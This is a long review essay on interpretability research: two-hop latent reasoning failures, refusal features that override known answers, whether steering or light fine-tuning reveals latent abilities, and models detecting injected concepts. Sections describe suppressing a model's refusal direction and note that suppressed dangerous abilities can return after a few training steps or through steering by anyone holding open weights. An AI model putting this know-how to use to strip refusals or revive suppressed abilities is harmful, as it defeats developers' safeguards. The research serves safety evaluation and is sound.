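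The network had computed the intermediate entity by layer 5, but the problem was in the layers above. For a question about a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only have to pass it on. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by predicting the final state from the state at layer 5 with a linear formula, which worked almost perfectly for single facts and much less well for two-step questions. Training on a single fact therefore doesn't teach the upper layers to look that fact up.

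Two remedies support this diagnosis. One was to train only the upper layers on the missing facts, using internal states as input instead of words. This greatly improved accuracy on the questions that had failed, without further two-step examples. The other was to use a looped model, whose top four layers have the same weights as its bottom four. The model runs the same layers twice, so every fact is available for both steps, and it generalised to all four kinds of question. Back-patching also reuses earlier layers, but researchers do it by hand.

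Most facts in a large language model's training data appear in many different contexts, so its upper layers may learn more of them than this small network's did. The results in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) are consistent with that. Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o couldn't combine two invented facts they had just learned in training, but they could succeed when one of the facts was real.

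### Lost or too weak

Lateness may not explain every failure. Yao, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *CaKE*, divided two-step errors by whether the model could ever use the second fact in combination. Suppose a model fails to name the capital of Dostoyevsky's country of citizenship, although it knows both that he was Russian and that Moscow is the capital of Russia. In some cases, the model correctly answers a different two-step question that also depends on the capital of Russia. In others, it fails every such question. For Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes gave these results at the last word of the question:

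| | Model answers correctly | Model fails, but uses the second fact in another question | Model fails every question that needs the second fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate entity is readable | 67.8% | 59.8% | 17.7% |
| Final answer is readable | 56.5% | 22.7% | 18.3% |

When the model fails every such question, "Russia" rarely reaches the last word, and when it does, it gets there only around layer 21 of 32, compared with layer 13 for correct answers. When the model can use the fact elsewhere, "Russia" usually reaches the last word, but "Moscow" often doesn't follow. Yao and colleagues suggest that the signal is present but too weak to trigger the second lookup.

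If their account is right, copying the state from the end of the first half of the question to the last word should help when the intermediate entity never arrives there. Back-patching should help when the entity arrives too weakly, because it would strengthen the signal. The results mostly followed this pattern in both models they tested. But back-patching also gives earlier layers another chance to look up the fact, so its success fits Biran and colleagues' explanation equally well. The evidence that some entities never arrive is stronger than the evidence that others arrive too weakly.

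Yao and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the intermediate entity, since information that can be read from a model's internal state may have no effect on its answer. For the prompt "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is", they replaced the representation of France at the last word with one of China, which should change the answer to "Renminbi" if the model uses that representation. Such replacements worked in 85% of cases in Llama 3 8B and 97% in Qwen2.5-7B.

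The same weakness appears when researchers edit a fact in a model's weights. After an edit that changed the baseball player Eddie Mathews' citizenship from American to British, a model gave his new citizenship correctly but still named Washington as the capital of his country. With ROME, a standard editing method, Llama 3 8B got 86.8% of the individual facts in a benchmark right, but only 17.6% of the questions that combined them. When Yao and colleagues instead trained the model on small tasks that required combining the new fact with other information, accuracy rose to 57.3% on the combined questions and 90.6% on the individual facts.

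### Do models really work in steps?

In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) dispute the idea that models go through the steps in order. They tested GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four steps. If each step depends on the one before, the first intermediate entity should become readable in an earlier layer than the final answer. For two-step questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the intermediate entity became readable at layer 4.6 on average and the final answer at layer 10.1. For four-step questions the order was reversed, with the final answer first readable at the last word around layer 4.2 and the first intermediate entity at the subject of the question around layer 5.6.

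On this account, the early layers recall many related entities at once, with varying probability, sometimes including the final answer. Attention in later layers then selects the answer from these entities. The step-by-step sequence in two-step questions is only the most likely path.

The two accounts predict different errors. If Biran and colleagues are right, errors should occur when the first step finishes late. Liu and colleagues expect errors when the early layers recall the answer too weakly or the later layers fail to select it, even if the first step finishes on time. They do find that final answers are less readable in the early layers when a model fails. Back-patching can't show which account is right, because inserting a late state into an early layer also adds to what the early layers recall.

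An answer that appears so early could partly be a guess from the wording at the end of the question. For example, a model might favour "English" for any question about an official language. Liu and colleagues accept something close to this when they call early recall an "intuition-like" signal. When they disrupted early activity near the end of the question, the effect was strong in GPT-J but much weaker in Llama 3 8B, where the subject of the question mattered more. Their results are good evidence against a strict sequence for long questions, especially in weaker models. They found no reversal for two-step questions, so their results don't challenge the sequence there.

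### Two-step questions in 2026

The models in these experiments are small or old by the standards of 2026, but the problem persists in much larger ones. Detkov, Karish and colleagues (2026), in *ImplicitHop*, tested recent open models with written reasoning turned off. They kept a question only if the model answered each of its component facts correctly when asked separately. The results for DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron were:

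| Number of facts to combine | Facts in memory only | Facts stated in the prompt under invented names |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37–64% | 100% |
| 3 | – | at least 94% |
| 4 or more | at most 12% | falls steeply, to 29% for Kimi with 6 facts |

The prompts in the last column also contained 16 irrelevant chains of facts, so the models had to follow the right one. They always did when the chain had two facts. The models can therefore recall the facts and follow a chain of two, but often can't do both together. One possible reason is that attention can retrieve a fact in the prompt at many layers, while a memorised fact may be available at only some of them.

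Smaller models may not even have learned to follow the chain. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) tested models of up to 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens. It gave them three people's birth years and three statements, each saying that another person was born in the same year as one of the first three. It then asked for the birth year of one of these other people. None of the models reliably beat guessing, which would be right a third of the time.

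At least one leading model does much better from memory. In an informal test, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning without...*, Rohan Subramani compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 prompts, with at least 20 attempts at each. One prompt required the model to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the element with that atomic number. Tesla has five letters, so the answer is boron. Astra was right every time and Sol 30% of the time. When the prompt instead described Belgrade as the national capital farthest downstream on the Danube, Astra was right 70% of the time and Sol never was. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly obscure, and Sol two or three.

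Astra is a looped transformer, and Subramani suspects that looping helps because it gives the model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers. That would fit Zhang and colleagues' results with a small looped model. But Astra and Sol probably differ in many other ways, and Subramani says OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model rather than to looping.

### When a refusal overrides the answer

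One mechanism can also produce the right answer while another overrides it. Anthropic's "On the Biology of a Large Language Model," which traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku, describes a possible way for this to happen in its study of how the model declines to answer questions.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays (the name is invented or at least obscure), the model apologised and replied that it couldn't find a record of him. Some of its features promoted naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promoted an apology more strongly. The "can't answer" features seem to be on by default whenever a user addresses the assistant, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features for known names and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball".

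To test this, the researchers activated the known-answer features in the Batkin question, which made the model name a seemingly random sport, such as chess. When they weakened those features in the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave answers like "Underspecified", although it could name Jordan's sport without the intervention. *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando et al., 2024) had already found directions in other models that track whether a name is familiar, and used them to make a model refuse questions about names it knew.

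These interventions show that a refusal can block an answer the model is able to give, but they don't show how often this happens on ordinary prompts. The Anthropic researchers had to change the features by large amounts compared with their normal activity. Activating the unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question, so the researchers had probably found only part of the mechanism. In separate work, Anthropic researchers found a more natural example. When a model plays a child, its "I don't know" features become more active, even for a question it can normally answer.

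The opposite error occurs without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the title of a famous paper that he didn't write. Some of the known-name features were active, which weakened the default refusal, and the model then produced a plausible guess. When the researchers strongly inhibited those features, the model declined to answer. Recognising Karpathy's name was correct, and suppressing the refusal for a familiar name is generally correct too. The mistake came from using familiarity with the name as a sign that the model knew the answer to this question.

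### Why working parts are not enough

Researchers usually test a part under conditions that suit it. To check whether a model knows who John Lennon's spouse was, they put Lennon's name in the prompt, where the first layer can read it. In the two-step question, the same lookup has to start from an internal state that forms partway through the network, at a different position. The chance of a right answer is roughly:

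chance that the first step succeeds × chance that the second step succeeds with the first step's output × chance that nothing overrides the result

Asking about the two facts separately roughly measures the first factor, but for the second factor it shows only whether the lookup works when the name is in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues kept only the two-step questions for which a model answered both separate questions correctly, yet the models still got 36% to 63% of them wrong. Missing facts can't explain these failures, so the failures must come from how the models combine the facts.

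Whether such a failure means that the model lacks the ability depends on where the fault is. Millière and Rathkopf call a failure auxiliary if its cause lies outside the parts that explain the model's successes. If a refusal blocks "Basketball", the fault is clearly outside the parts that recall Jordan's sport. In Zhang and colleagues' small network, the upper layers never learned to look up some of the facts, so part of the ability is missing. Errors in large models may be of either kind, and we can't tell which from a successful back-patch, because it can make up for a missing lookup as well as a weak signal.

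## When does steering or a little training reveal an ability that was already there?

Back-patching is one of several ways to help a model succeed where it would otherwise fail. Researchers can also steer a model, by adding a pattern called a steering vector to its internal activity while it runs, or fine-tune it, by training it further on a small new dataset. If the model then succeeds, it may already have had the ability, or the intervention may have supplied something it lacked.

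The difference between revealing an ability and teaching it matters when developers train a model to stop doing something dangerous. If a few more training steps bring the behaviour back, the first round of training may only have hidden the ability. If relearning the behaviour takes as long as learning it from scratch, the ability was probably gone.

### Wrappers and revived abilities

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, studied small models whose abilities they had chosen. In one experiment, they trained a transformer to count how often a letter occurs in a string, almost always the letter a and rarely b. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that always contained exactly one more b than a, so the model could succeed either by learning to count b or by counting a and adding 1.

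It seems to have done the second, because it did well only on strings with the same built-in difference. Jain and colleagues call a small addition like this a wrapper. It leaves the old ability in place but changes what the model does with the result. When fine-tuning had changed the weights only slightly, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count a's and lowered its accuracy on the new task. The researchers picked neurons whose removal helped the old task, so the selection itself could have improved the result somewhat, but deleting a dozen neurons can't add much. A linear probe could still recover the number of a's, and the deletions show that the rest of the network could turn this number into an answer.

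Another test was to retrain the model on its old task and see how quickly the ability came back. Jain and colleagues did this with models that write simple children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. For comparison, they also trained a model that had never seen a story with a twist to write them. The table shows the share of stories with a twist for the fine-tuning method that suppressed twists most.

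| Training steps | Models that had learned to write twists | Model that had never seen twists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 12% |
| 30 | 44–56% | 31% |
| 300 | 69–81% | 44% |
| 3,000 | 75–81% | 81% |

All the models in the table looked equally incapable at the start, but those that had once written twists relearned much faster. After 3,000 steps the comparison model had caught up, so success after that much training doesn't show what was there before. The figures are rough, because each seems to come from only a few stories (nearly all are multiples of one sixteenth). Still, all six fine-tuned models in the experiment were ahead of the comparison model at both 30 and 300 steps. Fast relearning shows that something useful survived, though perhaps not the whole ability.

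### Abilities that appear before prompts can reach them

A model can also gain an ability during training before ordinary prompts bring it out. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained small image generators on large red, large blue and small red circles. They asked for small blue circles, which the models had never seen. With ordinary prompts, some of the five training runs began to produce them reliably after about 8,000 steps, and others never did.

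Two other methods worked in every run from about 6,000 steps. One strengthened the internal components for the requested properties, such as blue, and the other exaggerated the colour in the input. Neither method worked on the same models slightly earlier in training, so adding blue wasn't enough by itself, and something in the models had changed by step 6,000.

To see what the later training contributed, Park and colleagues took the part that processes the prompt from a finished model and put it into earlier snapshots of the same model. Ordinary prompts then began to work at about the same point in training as the other two methods. The last stage of training therefore seems mainly to connect the prompt to an ability the model already has.

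The researchers found a similar gap with photographs of faces. A model that had seen no images of women with hats didn't produce any from an ordinary prompt within 2 million training steps, although intervening on its internals began to produce them at around 500,000 steps. These are small image generators, and the researchers only conjecture that the same happens in large models.

### Steering a base model to reason

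The best-known test in language models concerns mathematical reasoning. A base model has had only its initial training on text. Developers have two main ways to turn it into a "thinking" model, which writes out long solutions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model attempts many problems, and training makes it more likely to produce the attempts that reached the right answer. In distillation, the model learns to imitate solutions written by a stronger model.

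Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, asked how much of the difference they could rebuild by steering the base model:

1. They sorted the sentences in a thinking model's solutions into 5 to 15 categories, according to the model's internal activity. Typical categories are checking a result, backtracking and setting a subgoal.
2. For each category, they trained a steering vector in the base model. They looked at the places where the two models preferred different next words, and adjusted the vector until the base model tended to choose the thinking model's word.
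3. To solve a new problem, they ran both models side by side. Where the models agreed on the next word, they used it. Where the models disagreed, the thinking model's activity determined the category, and the base model chose the next word with that category's vector added.

The score is the share of the performance gap that steering closes:

gap recovered = (steered base model − base model) ÷ (thinking model − base model)

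The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for three thinking models built from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Thinking model | Training | Base model | Steered base model | Thinking model's accuracy | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | RL | 69.5% | 95.5% | 97.2% | 94% |
| R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 69.4% | 78.4% | 97.6% | 32% |
| QwQ-32B | Both | 69.7% | 77.9% | 97.9% | 29% |

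Across three sets of maths problems and four sizes of model, steering recovered an average of 76% of the gap for models trained with RL alone and 11% for the other five models. The 76% recovery required steering at only about 5% to 12% of words or word pieces. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning moves it already has, while distillation teaches new moves.

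The controls show that the details of the steering matter. The full method recovered about 77% of the gap for the two RL models in these tests. Random vectors of the same size made the base model perform worse than it did without steering, and the right vectors in randomly chosen categories recovered only 20% to 28% of the gap.

Such sparse steering can contain enough information to spell out the answers, although the researchers also argue that it can't. In a solution of 500 tokens with 30 steered positions, the choice among 15 categories at each one can carry up to 117 bits in total, and a three-digit answer needs only 10. Still, it is hard to see how a vector for "check the result" could encode a number, since the vectors are the same for every problem. A more realistic worry is that a push towards checking at exactly the right moment gives a hint about where the mistake is. The thinking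 model provides that hint, and it may already have worked out the solution.

The low figure for distillation is also ambiguous. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors may have failed to capture moves that the base model could make. The training method also does not settle, in general, whether an ability was already there. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that imitation can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced alone, while RL can merely make accessible behaviour more likely.

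### New skills or sharper old ones?

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) separated the effects of a few words from the effects of many. They used 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American maths competition for school students, to compare Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained with RL.

| How the solution is written | Accuracy on a single attempt |
|---|---|
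| Base model alone | 10.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| The same, with the base model's own first choice wherever the two models disagree | 14.7% |
| Base model, with the RL model's first choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| RL model alone | 19.3% |

Starting the base model's responses with "Alright", as the RL model always does, recovered about a third of the gain from RL. The word is the same for every problem, so it can't contain a hint about any particular one. The improvement came from mathematical ability the base model already had.

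Most of the gain came from the later replacements, which affected only about 4% of positions. At those positions the RL model chose the next word, so it did supply something specific to each problem. Using the base model's own first choice there instead helped much less. Fixed rules did worse still. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at places like those where the RL model pauses, accuracy fell to 4.5%.

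This only partly fits the idea that RL teaches a model when to use its existing moves. In a sample of successful solutions, three quarters of the replacements were ordinary wording changes, and fewer than 3% involved openings or pauses. The wording changes may reflect choices between existing moves, but the experiment doesn't show this.

Giving a model many attempts at each problem provides a different kind of evidence. The base model solved 61.6% of the AIME problems at least once in 256 attempts, and the RL model solved 61.4%. This suggests RL made correct solutions more frequent without making new problems solvable. But some of the base model's successes may be luck, because AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time.

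*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school maths problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The original model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, and its average success rate on a single attempt was 23.5%, so luck is a poor explanation for the result. Longer training did produce a modest but real gain in reasoning, from 30.0% to 40.8%.

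Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that making old skills more reliable can itself create a new ability. Suppose a problem has five steps, and a model gets each step right 30% of the time. If the steps are independent, its chance of solving the whole problem is:

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.0024

If training raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the chance of solving the problem becomes 0.7⁵ = 0.168. The model goes from solving it about once in 400 attempts to about once in 6.

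The researchers tested this with invented systems of algebra, so that the models couldn't have seen the problems before. The models practised only single steps and were then tested on problems with two to five steps. Training enabled the models to solve 22.6% of the problems they had previously failed in all 128 attempts, counting a problem as solved if at least one of eight new attempts succeeded. On the newly solved problems, the average success rate was about 60%.

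Wang and colleagues treat a problem as beyond a model if the model fails it 128 times in a row. That classification depends heavily on the number of attempts. In their own example, a model with a success rate of 0.0024 has a 27% chance of solving the problem at least once in 128 attempts, and a 91% chance in 1,000. People who say that RL only sharpens old skills could therefore cite the same result as support.

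Much of this dispute is about what "ability" means. The five-step ability was there before training if one lucky success in hundreds of attempts is enough, but not if an ability requires reliable success. Under either definition, most of its components were already there.

### Latent and absent abilities

Steering should bring out a latent ability but fail where the ability is absent. Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this by moving steering vectors between models. They measured how a model's internal activity changes when the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning instead of an immediate answer, then used a linear formula to convert that change into a vector for a larger or smaller model from the same family. They added the vector to the second model's activity while it answered prompts that didn't ask for reasoning. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K.

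| Model | Immediate answer | Steered | Prompt asks for steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B, with a vector from the 14B model | 9.2% | 56.0% | 64.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, with a vector from the 2B model | 3.0% | 60.1% | 66.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, with a vector from the 9B model | 5.8% | 9.5% | 13.3% |

The 2B Gemma model can hardly solve these problems even when prompted to work in steps, yet a vector from it raises the 9B model's score from 3.0% to 60.1%. The vector can't have carried over an ability that the 2B model lacks, so it must have activated something already in the 9B model. A vector from the more capable 9B model did little for the 2B model.

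For a harder kind of mathematical reasoning, Balasubramanian and colleagues took the vector from the difference between a base model and its fully trained version. A vector from the 4B versions of Qwen3 raised the 14B base model from 61.1% to 71.3% on one maths test, above the 67.8% of the fully trained 14B model. The fully trained 4B model scored 75.6%, so 67.8% is an unusually low score to beat, and the comparison somewhat overstates how well the method works. The source model was also good at the task this time, which makes it harder to rule out that the vector supplied some of the ability.

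Showing that a model lacks an ability is harder than showing that the ability is latent. Prompting and steering both improved Gemma-2-2B only a little, while further training by its developers improved it far more. We would expect this if the ability was missing, but another prompt or steering vector might have worked.

### Detecting an injected concept

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic found that language models can sometimes report that someone has altered their internal activity. Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, investigated how models do this, mainly in Google's open model Gemma 3 27B.

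They computed steering vectors for 500 concepts, such as bread, justice and orchids. On some trials they injected one of these vectors into a middle layer, and on control trials they injected nothing. In the prompt, they explained the procedure and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. Another language model judged the replies.

How a model detects an injection is harder to explain than how it names the injected concept, because adding a vector for bread makes the word "bread" more likely anyway. The text is the same with or without an injection, so the model can tell the trials apart only by something in its own activity. A high detection rate means little if the model also reports injections on control trials, which are false positives. At the researchers' standard injection strength, Gemma reported about 39% of injections and had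 no false positives.

The mechanism has two stages:

1. Features that Macar and colleagues call evidence carriers become more active as the injection gets stronger. They occur mostly in the layers just after it. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and different concepts activate different ones. Some are related to the concept, such as geological terms for granite, and others respond to interjections or abrupt changes in a text.
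2. Gate features in later layers promote the answer "No". They are most active when there is no injection. The evidence carriers suppress them, which allows the model to answer "Yes".

To test this, the researchers returned the strongest gates to their activity without an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' activity from injected runs into control runs, the model falsely reported an injection up to 25% of the time. Disabling the evidence carriers roughly doubled the main gate's activity. When the researchers began the model's reply with "Yes", returning the gates to normal had a much smaller effect on its ability to name the concept, so naming must rely largely on other components.

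### Suppressing refusal

Chat models learn to deny having thoughts, and Macar and colleagues suspected that this was hiding some detections. To test this, they suppressed a direction in the model's activity associated with refusing requests. They used weaker injections for this comparison because strong ones made the altered model incoherent.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Reports an injection when there is one | Reports an injection when there is none |
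|---|---|---|
| Base model | about 40% | 42% |
| Chat model | 10.8% | 0% |
| Chat model with refusal suppressed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The base model reports injections just as often when there are none, so its apparent lead over the chat model doesn't show that it can detect them. The chat model can distinguish trials with an injection from those without, and it does so far more often once refusal is removed. The share of trials on which it both detected the injection and named the right concept rose from 4.6% to 24.1%.

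Because false positives also rose, the altered model may be better at detecting injections or just readier to report them. A standard calculation from psychology can help tell which. Suppose the model has an internal signal that varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, with the same spread whether or not there is an injection, and that the model answers "Yes" when the signal passes a threshold. The detection rate of 63.8% and false-positive rate of 7.3% then imply that injections raise the average signal by about 1.8 standard deviations. If we keep that difference and raise the threshold until detection falls to the unaltered model's 10.8%, false positives fall to about 0.1%, close to the 0% observed.

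The figures are therefore consistent with the change making the model more likely to report injections, but no better at detecting them. This supports the idea that the intervention revealed an ability the model already had. It also means we shouldn't read the rise from 10.8% to 63.8% as a sixfold improvement in the model's sensitivity.

### A trained vector

Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector to improve detection of injected concepts and added it to the model's activity on every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts, with equal numbers of injected and control trials, and tested it on 100 others. On the new concepts, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points and false positives stayed at zero. The share of trials on which the model both detected the injection and named the concept rose by 54.7 points.

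The vector was the same on every trial, so it couldn't indicate whether a concept had been injected or which one. That information had to come from the model's response to the injection. False positives didn't rise, so the vector hadn't merely made the model more likely to say "Yes".

The evidence that the vector uses the original mechanism is less clear. With the vector, detection depended on where the researchers injected the concept much as it had before, which suggests that the vector amplified existing components. But the main gate became less important, and features in later layers contributed more. The vector may have released the model's existing sensitivity to injections and also given it a somewhat different way to report them.

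### Where the ability came from

The base model lacks more than a willingness to report injections. The main gate's characteristic response to them is much weaker in that model, and Macar and colleagues found no layer there on which detection depended. They conclude that later training built the gates rather than activating existing ones.

Snapshots of another open model, OLMo-3.1-32B, show that it first told the trials apart after preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. After the earlier stage of training on example answers, it still had more false positives than detections. When the researchers reproduced the effect of preference training with 5,000 pairs, detections exceeded false positives by 14.4 percentage points, compared with 0.6 points when they shuffled which answer was labelled better.

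That is little training for a new ability, and the training data didn't need to cover any particular subject. The base model may already have many of the evidence carriers, with preference training mainly adding a default "No" for them to suppress, but the published tests don't settle this. The chat model clearly had the ability before anyone suppressed refusal, while the base model may have had only some of the necessary parts.

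### What the models detect

The ability is also narrower than "introspection" might suggest. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) found that models can detect that something is unusual even when they can't reliably identify the concept. Their wrong guesses tend to be common, concrete words such as "apple". *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) asks whether the models represent their own states at all, or only respond to an irregularity and report it.

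In *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these difficulties by using a test without yes-or-no answers or a judge. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text, or nowhere, and the model had to give the position or answer "none". Three models from different families gave the right position 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. With random vectors of the same size, the models did worse than guessing, so they respond to something about the concept vectors beyond their size. The researchers had selected concepts that worked well in earlier trials, so the scores don't apply to concepts in general.

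They too found a two-part mechanism. One group of attention heads affects whether the model reports a position at all, and one or two later heads help determine which position it reports. Macar and colleagues had found no single attention head that mattered much for detection. The tests and models differ, so both findings may be right, but we can't assume that one circuit explains both.

### How to tell release from supply

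When an intervention adds less, more of the success must come from the model. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) makes this measurable by defining the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, and comparing this length with and without access to a model. Programs of a few kilobytes could bring pretrained models to strong performance in mathematics, translation and following instructions. But this often took megabytes or even gigabytes before the models' later training, and less than a kilobyte afterwards.

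On this scale, the word "Alright" takes a few bytes. The vector for detecting injections has 5,376 numbers, or about 11 kilobytes at two bytes each. Size alone can mislead because some abilities need only a very short program. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, for example, fits in one line of code. If a model can find common divisors only after someone gives it that line, the line supplied the ability. The relevant measure is how much the model shortens the program needed for the task.

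It also matters whether the help changes from case to case. If another model chooses the words for each question, those words can contain the answer. A fixed word or vector can't contain the answer to a particular question, but fixed help can still teach the model a general method or lead it to memorise the training cases, so researchers need to test it on new ones. After extensive fine-tuning, even success on new cases may not show that the ability was already there. Macar and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning raised the detection of injected concepts to 95.5%, with no false positives. *Can LLMs Introspect?* notes that such training may install a mechanism for the task without revealing a general ability.

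Researchers should look for errors that steering or training could cause, as well as those it corrects. The new errors would be false positives in detection and, in mathematics, wrong answers to problems that the model used to get right. Researchers should also run tests that ought to fail, such as steering with random vectors of the same size. A better test is to apply the same steering or training to a model that never learned the ability, as with the stories without twists, or to an earlier snapshot of the same model.

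A circuit is the strongest evidence that an ability was already there if researchers find it before they intervene. Gemma's chat model detected some injections without help, and the gates and evidence carriers were operating when it did. If a circuit appears only during the intervention, it may be one of the artificial pathways that patching can create.

### Whose ability is it?

The steered base models of Venhoff and colleagues are like a student who knows every technique in a maths course but needs a tutor to say when to use each one and when to check the result. Most people would say the student can carry out the steps but can't yet solve the problems alone. If RL teaches a model when to use its reasoning moves, it teaches an important part of reasoning, and a base model that needs a thinking model's help lacks that part.

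Suppressing refusal is different because it removes an obstacle without giving the model any information about the trial. The chat model therefore has the ability to detect injections in a fuller sense, although the unaltered model reports only about one weak injection in ten. Under the conditional definition of a capability, an accurate claim about this ability must include suppressing refusal as one of its conditions.

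The relevant conditions depend on the purpose. Someone who wants to use a model for maths needs to know what it does unaided. Someone assessing how people could misuse an open model should count any ability that a small vector or a few training steps can release, because anyone with the weights can apply them. When only the developer can alter a model, abilities that a prompt can release matter more. The ability to detect injected concepts may be one of them. Macar and colleagues cite an experiment on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in which adding accurate information about introspection to the prompt raised detection from 0.3% to 39.9%.

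## Can knowing the mechanism predict where a model will succeed?

Much of the evidence so far is against inferring a capability from a mechanism. The best evidence for it comes from researchers who found a mechanism by studying a model on familiar inputs, then used it to predict which unfamiliar inputs the model would get right.

### Counterfactual simulation and value probing

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) start by assuming that a model that answers familiar questions by a systematic method should usually answer a new question correctly if it still applies that method, and be more likely to fail if it doesn't.

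The researchers take an account of the model's method from earlier work. It specifies the causal variables, which are the intermediate results that the answer depends on, such as whether the repeated name in an IOI prompt came first or second. They collect familiar questions that the model answers correctly, and use distributed alignment search to find the directions in the model's activity that carry each variable.

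They can then test a new question by counterfactual simulation:

1. Run the model on the new question and record its activity along the directions for one variable.
2. Copy that activity into runs on several familiar questions that the model answered correctly.
3. Work out what the method would answer on each familiar question if the variable had the value it should have in the new one.
4. Count how often the patched runs give that answer.

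score = patched runs that give the expected answer ÷ all patched runs

A high score means that the new question has produced a clear value in the model's activity, and later layers can use that value regardless of what else is in the prompt.

Value probing avoids the extra runs. The researchers train a linear probe on the same directions to tell the variable's possible values apart, using only familiar questions that the model got right. The score for a new question is the probability that the probe gives to the most likely value. If the probe gives "first" 0.97 and "second" 0.03, the score is 0.97, but if it gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the score is only 0.55 and the researchers expect the model to make an error.

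### Prices in another currency

One of the five tasks asks Llama-3-8B-Instruct whether a price falls within a range, as in "Does the following item cost between $5 and $12? Item: $8.50". The model seems to check whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one, and to answer "Yes" if both are true. Replacing the dollar sign with a lira sign lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%, even though the calculation is the same.

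Suppose the model answers "Yes" to the question above with prices in lira. To check whether it compared the price with the upper bound, the researchers could use a familiar question about a $7.20 item and a range of $3 to $6. The price is above the lower bound but also above the upper one, so the model answers "No". If they copy the upper-bound result from the lira question into this one, the answer should change to "Yes". If this happens with most such questions, the model probably made the comparison in lira too. If it rarely happens, the model may have reached "Yes" another way, and that answer is less trustworthy.

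Huang and colleagues tested each method on equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The table gives each method's AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Method | Dollar sign | Lira sign |
|---|---|---|
| Model's confidence in its answer (best version) | 0.804 | 0.631 |
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | 0.955 | 0.627 |
| Value probing | 0.888 | 0.777 |
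| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The ordinary probe, which read the activity at the last word of the prompt, was the best method for dollars but nearly useless for lira. Applying it to the directions that carry the causal variables raised its lira score only a little, to 0.693. So reading those directions doesn't fully explain the advantage of counterfactual simulation here.

### The other tasks

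The researchers changed each task's conditions in two ways. The table shows one of these changes for each task, with the best score from either confidence or probes that ignore the mechanism.

| Task | Change | Best baseline | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the price in the range? | Lira sign | 0.631 | 0.856 |
| Which name is not repeated? (IOI) | Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.997 |
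| Which country is the city in? | Both examples in the prompt from one country | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | Extra option saying "The correct answer is A" | 0.770 | 0.810 |
| Withhold the title of a Harry Potter book | Reworded question | 0.739 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation did best in eight of the ten changed conditions, and Huang and colleagues report that it improved the average AUC by 13.84% over earlier methods. It helped most where researchers knew the mechanism well. For the exam questions, which range from law to algebra, they knew only how the model selects one of the listed options. The method helped only a little there, and on unchanged exam questions the model's confidence was a slightly better predictor.

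The advantage of counterfactual simulation over confidence also depends on how much a change lowers the model's accuracy. When both examples in the city task were from Vietnam, the model was right 89% of the time, and confidence and counterfactual simulation had almost the same AUC (0.933 and 0.932). With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72% and the AUC for confidence to 0.739, while counterfactual simulation stayed at 0.931.

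### What these predictions leave out

These methods need an existing account of the mechanism, and someone has to check the model's answers to enough familiar questions. Distributed alignment search also assumes that the variables lie along straight directions, which isn't always true. Each prediction by counterfactual simulation takes many runs of the model, and Huang and colleagues didn't try it on a 70-billion-parameter model because it would have taken too much computing.

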